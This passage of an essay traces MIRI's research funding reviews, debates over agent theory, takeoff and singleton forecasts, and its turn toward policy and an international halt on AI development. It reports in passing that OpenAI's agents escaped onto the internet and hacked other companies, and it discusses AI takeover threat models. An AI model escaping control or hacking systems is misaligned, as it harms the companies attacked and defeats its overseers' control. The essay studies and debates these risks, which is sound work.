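In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged the kind of outside review that the 2013 comment had suggested. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

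Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation on it and reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

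Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proofs in a theorem-proving system, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison sounds damning for an institute with a budget of about $2 million, although MIRI had also produced other work in that time.

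The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it settled on $500,000. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and bringing people into the field, and it did not fully trust its own verdict on the research. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

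MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms "reasonable" but pointed out that two papers they had judged unimportant had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that either it had explained the papers badly or outsiders could not easily see their importance from the text alone. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was correct, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. But a donor who accepts this loses the most obvious way to check MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative.

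### Dewey's critique and the larger grant

The following year, Dewey explained his doubts in more detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed that AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing well enough to be confident it was aligned. But he thought there was only about a 25% chance that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to early advanced AI systems. He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, even though AIXI had been available for years.

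Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and a 10% chance once he accounted for that other work. He was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If this worked, he thought MIRI's theory would add little.

Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the theory, and he also counted this against it. He saw a good objection, since he considered MIRI's decision theory an important advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had shown much more interest in other topics MIRI had proposed, including corrigibility, so he doubted that MIRI's odd style and distance from academia could explain their lack of enthusiasm.

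In the comments, Soares agreed that AIXI had had limited influence, but said this was partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of what he had in mind. He said Bayesian arguments help people justify methods in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

He also corrected Dewey's summary of MIRI's case, which said that minor design mistakes lead to catastrophe. Soares meant early choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. The designers of the C programming language made a similarly small choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

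Dewey and Soares differed most over when researchers would find out that they needed the theory. Dewey expected weaker AI systems to fail first in ways that researchers could learn from, although he accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems. If he was right, it made sense to experiment first and develop the theory if the experiments showed it was needed. Soares thought it would be especially hard to work out late in a project how to direct a system's reasoning at the right problem, in which case waiting for the experiments could be fatal. Neither had much direct evidence in 2017, and the argument continued. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still counted this research among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

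Even at 10%, Dewey wanted somebody to fund the work, since other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it and was ambivalent about helping it grow. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which more than doubled its yearly support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explained that a widely respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it was more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

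This partly supports MIRI's answer to the 2016 review, because an outside expert came to admire the line of work that earlier reviewers had dismissed. It also suggests that outsiders could recognise a strong result when MIRI had one. But this was only one reviewer, and a good theorem is not evidence that engineers will need it.

### A larger budget

In December 2017 MIRI's annual fundraiser passed its third and final target. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's lifetime total as $15.9 million, more than twice the sum of the three grants described here. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes next with $5.4 million.

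From 2019 to 2024 MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, at least three times as much as in 2015. Spending was highest in 2020, when the team was largest, and lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back. Because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it did not have to ask the public for money for several years. At the end of 2024 MIRI had enough money for about two more years, but it did not know who would pay for its new work on policy and public communication (MIRI 2024).

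MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in late 2025. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left at the end (MIRI, 2025). It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million at its projected budget for 2026, so it set a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

The drive brought in about $3.4 million including the match, a little over half the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called this the strongest fundraising result in the organization's history. About 350 people gave an average of roughly $5,100 each before matching, about twice the 2015 figure. More than half were new donors, and most of the money arrived in the last week of December. The donors were mainly paying for communication and governance work, so their gifts are weak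 evidence about whether Hurford was right to doubt the mathematics.

In June 2026 MIRI announced further major donations.

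## Two routes to safe AI, and MIRI's move from research to policy

Hurford doubted that MIRI's research would do any good. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong contributor, thought it might also do harm. He could easily imagine AI researchers succeeding by trial and error, or by imitating the brain, without MIRI's theory. He could also imagine MIRI publishing ideas that helped somebody build an unfriendly AI. He did not know how to tell whether MIRI's strategy was good on balance, and asked how Soares approached the problem.

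Soares replied that he could see only two routes to a good outcome. In the first, somebody builds from scratch an aligned AGI powerful enough to safely prevent misaligned systems from improving themselves explosively. The second is a very large amount of global coordination, which would let people proceed slowly or go straight to whole-brain emulation before anybody built a cruder AI modelled on the brain. Both looked hard to him. He thought the first was slightly more promising, though he strongly supported any attempt to make the second more feasible.

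Soares thought almost everything else ends in unfriendly AI, so if MIRI's research helped somebody build one, it would mostly bring forward a loss that was coming anyway. The same sort of research also seemed necessary to keep the first route open. He considered it a fair trade that the research "creates some wins and moves some losses sooner".

He gave the example of logical uncertainty, and said a good formal theory of it would quite likely make AGI arrive earlier. But he would rather have ten years before AGI, with practical systems built on a decade of formal understanding, than twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches bolted on at the end".

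### What the argument depends on

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is the default. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a good outcome without MIRI is 5%. MIRI's research adds 2 percentage points by making an aligned AGI possible, but the hurry it causes cuts the original chance by a tenth, or half a point, for a net gain of 1.5 points. If the chance without MIRI is instead 40%, a tenth of that is 4 points, so the same research causes a net loss of 2 points. Anyone who expects ordinary engineering to produce safe AI should therefore reject the trade, even if Soares was right about everything else.

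If MIRI finished its theory too late, or nobody used it, the world would face both the ten-year deadline and the hacks. Soares said little to Dai about that risk.

The reply also leaves out a drawback. Governments would have half as long to negotiate over AI if it arrived in ten years instead of twenty, so research that makes the first route possible by speeding up AI also makes the second harder. Soares rated the two routes nearly equal, so this drawback could be serious.

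When asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, Soares named policy work and international coordination. He explained that somebody has to make sure people actually build the aligned AI, and that this is much harder during an international arms race. Even his preferred route therefore needed some coordination. As director, he expected to spend much more of his own time on coordination and much less on particular mathematical problems.

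Soares added two rules of thumb. The first was that the best way to find the real problems is to start solving the apparent ones. The second was to put out a big fire without worrying too much about whether this might start worse fires elsewhere. That rule is sensible in an emergency, but it sets aside the risk of causing worse problems, which is what Dai was asking about.

### Timing, takeoff and a single dominant system

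Soares gave a 90% confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years" for the arrival of AI, or roughly 2020 to 2095, assuming no global catastrophe came first. He added, "That is to say, I don't know". He thought the most important uncertainties included how many major insights remained, how far ahead the front-runner would be and whether there would be an arms race.

He was more confident about what would happen next. If a system is better than people at designing AI, and has access to its own software and to new hardware, he thought it would be hard to keep it from improving rapidly. He saw three exceptions:

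- The best systems are severely short of hardware.
- Every operator of every system removes all incentive for it to improve itself.
- The first such system is strong enough to prevent all intelligence explosions and does not improve itself, because its makers designed it that way.

He considered the third the most plausible, though still a difficult target. It is also close to his first route to a good outcome.

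A reader objected that self-improvement might bring little benefit around the human level and might only take off at, say, 20 times that level. Soares replied that he thought he would be "superintelligent" pretty quickly if he had readable source code, money to speed up his thinking and the ability to make many copies of himself. His reply assumes that a mind's source code would be readable. Nobody can read a trained neural network in that way, although AI systems can still speed up the research that produces their successors.

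Soares expected that a singleton, a single system or group that dominates the world, would emerge in the long run. He thought many AIs could share power only if they stayed at about the same level for a long time. That might happen if developers published the early designs and the algorithms were so inefficient that everyone advanced slowly together. He pointed to the spread of agriculture and industry as cases in which a better way of doing things took over. Empires such as Rome had failed to eliminate weaker rivals and eventually declined, but he expected superintelligent systems to be better at "finishing the job".

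The best recent evidence on takeoff comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much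 of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose one doubling of AI capability takes six months and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The following doublings take three months, six weeks and so on, and the infinite series adds up to one year. Real research would reach some limit first, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

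Other METR results suggest a limit on what the models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on longer, more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. In one task the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

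Soares looks partly right about takeoff. AI is helping to improve AI, and a shortage of hardware has not stopped it. But he was describing what happens once a system is better than people at designing AI, and the acceleration at Anthropic began while the models still lacked a good researcher's judgement. Progress towards that point has been more gradual than his argument might suggest, and the part he called fast may still be to come. His forecast of a singleton is untested, since several companies are still competing.

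*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. That is less than 13 years after the session, near the early end of Soares's interval. He deserves only a little credit for this, because a 75-year interval is likely to contain the right date.

### Publishing, then not publishing

In 2015 Soares planned for MIRI to write more, publish more and work more closely with academia. He thought universities were much better at exploring a formally stated problem than at coming up with the formal statement. MIRI would state the problems formally, and many more people could then work on them.

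The obstacle was time, because three researchers were running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, doing new research, writing it up and trying to publish it in journals. Soares prioritized hiring, then writing. He expected about the same output in 2015 as the year before, a small handful of peer-reviewed papers and a larger handful of technical reports. He expected more and better publications from 2016.

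MIRI reversed this policy in its 2018 update. Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that some of the work could help people build more powerful AI, and he wanted researchers to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share. Writing for outsiders also took time away from their research.

The first of these reasons is Dai's worry. In 2015 Soares had described the risk of improving AI capabilities as necessary to keep the first route open, and three years later MIRI was trying to avoid that risk. But academics could not work on problems they had never seen, and other AI developers could not use a theory that MIRI kept secret. The secrecy policy made the most sense if MIRI expected to decide later what to release, or to build something itself. MIRI gave up on the main private project in 2020,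 before it had done much of either.

### The second route becomes the plan

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

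The next large change followed a period of deep pessimism. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" and wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. After ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public began to discuss extinction. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide shutdown was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week.

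In October 2023 Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive and Soares became its president. The next month Bourgon submitted a *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened the forum by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. At the start of the year, nobody at MIRI had expected that much interest.

Bourgon set out the new priorities in January 2024, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research, and it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had placed much more hope in alignment because such an agreement would be hard to get and enforce. It changed its priorities because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public response had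 been better than expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers the previous autumn, the median estimate was nine years until AGI.

MIRI was still comparing the two routes Soares had described to Dai, but it had reversed their ranking, more because it had lost hope in alignment than because it was confident in diplomacy. Bourgon thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

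Whole-brain emulation also came back into consideration. In 2015 Soares expected that work on copying a brain would probably produce a brain-like AI before a working emulation, so he saw little use in it unless the world coordinated. By 2024 he and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. That would take a long time, which is one reason they want such a long halt. Neither wants the halt to be permanent, and MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

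In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said more bluntly that it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a first step, it asked governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*). Soares gave the basic reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that engineers grow these AIs more than they craft them, and the AIs end up doing things nobody asked for. Dai's scenario of trial and error had come true, and Soares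 now began his case for a halt with it.

MIRI's governance researchers studied how a halt might happen. They compared four ways the world could respond to advanced AI, and *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) reports that only one avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, countries build the off switch and then probably use it for a long halt. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the specialised chips that large runs need, so that each side could check on the other.

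In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This was well short of asking for a halt, but a halt would need the same tools, which did not yet exist. That July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

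*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the engineer Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September. That autumn, MIRI began a post called "Meeting the moment" by citing his resignation, the calls for a slowdown and a series of incidents involving rogue AIs. It declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, also wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. He noted that MIRI had been warning of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had learned of the danger only recently.

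### Objections to the new direction

Some critics reject the case for doom. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, published a long reply to the book in November 2025. They treated the book as the nearest thing to a standard argument for doom, but complained that its claims were unfalsifiable and that it relied on theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces their reply with a reader's comments.

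They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. If a theory predicts disaster only from AIs more capable than any that exist, its supporters can explain away any amount of good behaviour before such AIs exist. But nobody can test the opposite claim in advance either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts some relevant evidence from after they wrote: in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. The incidents show AIs doing harmful things nobody wanted, which is part of the book's argument, but they don't show that a more capable AI would kill everyone.

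A narrower objection, raised by a reader in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay Soares co-wrote for MIRI, is that the essay's conclusions depend heavily on a very fast takeoff. The reader asked whether MIRI would conclude the same if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AGIs before superintelligence arrived, and thought that much time would make the chance of an AI takeover much harder to judge. Researchers could use the time to find mistakes and get help from the AIs themselves. The gradual acceleration METR measured strengthens this objection, although the time is less useful if companies spend it racing.

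Other critics share MIRI's fears but think it gave up on research too early. One commenter on the 2024 strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared this to physicists spending decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, until Einstein made rapid progress without that assumption. The commenter thought somebody might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. MIRI's own median estimate for AGI was similar, at nine years, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the odds of a breakthrough before then.

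Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the strategy. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but she thought research was what MIRI did best. She wanted more technical work on safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. She seems to have judged the near term well, since nearly three years later there is no international halt, while more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for ways to slow down.

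*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* draws a different lesson from the disagreement among experts. If intelligent people confidently disagree about how hard alignment is, the field probably doesn't understand the problem yet, and the sensible course is to both work hard on alignment and slow down. An institute of MIRI's size could not do everything, so it had to decide which of the two needed its help more.

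Short timelines are now a problem for MIRI's plan too. If Jurkovic's forecast is right, there may be only 6 to 12 months to arrange a pause or a serious slowdown. He thinks most non-technical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to produce results that soon. He suggests they lobby the AI companies and the state of California, and turn to the federal government if there is a much worse incident. MIRI put research second because it would take too long, but a treaty between rival powers could easily take longer than Jurkovic thinks is left.
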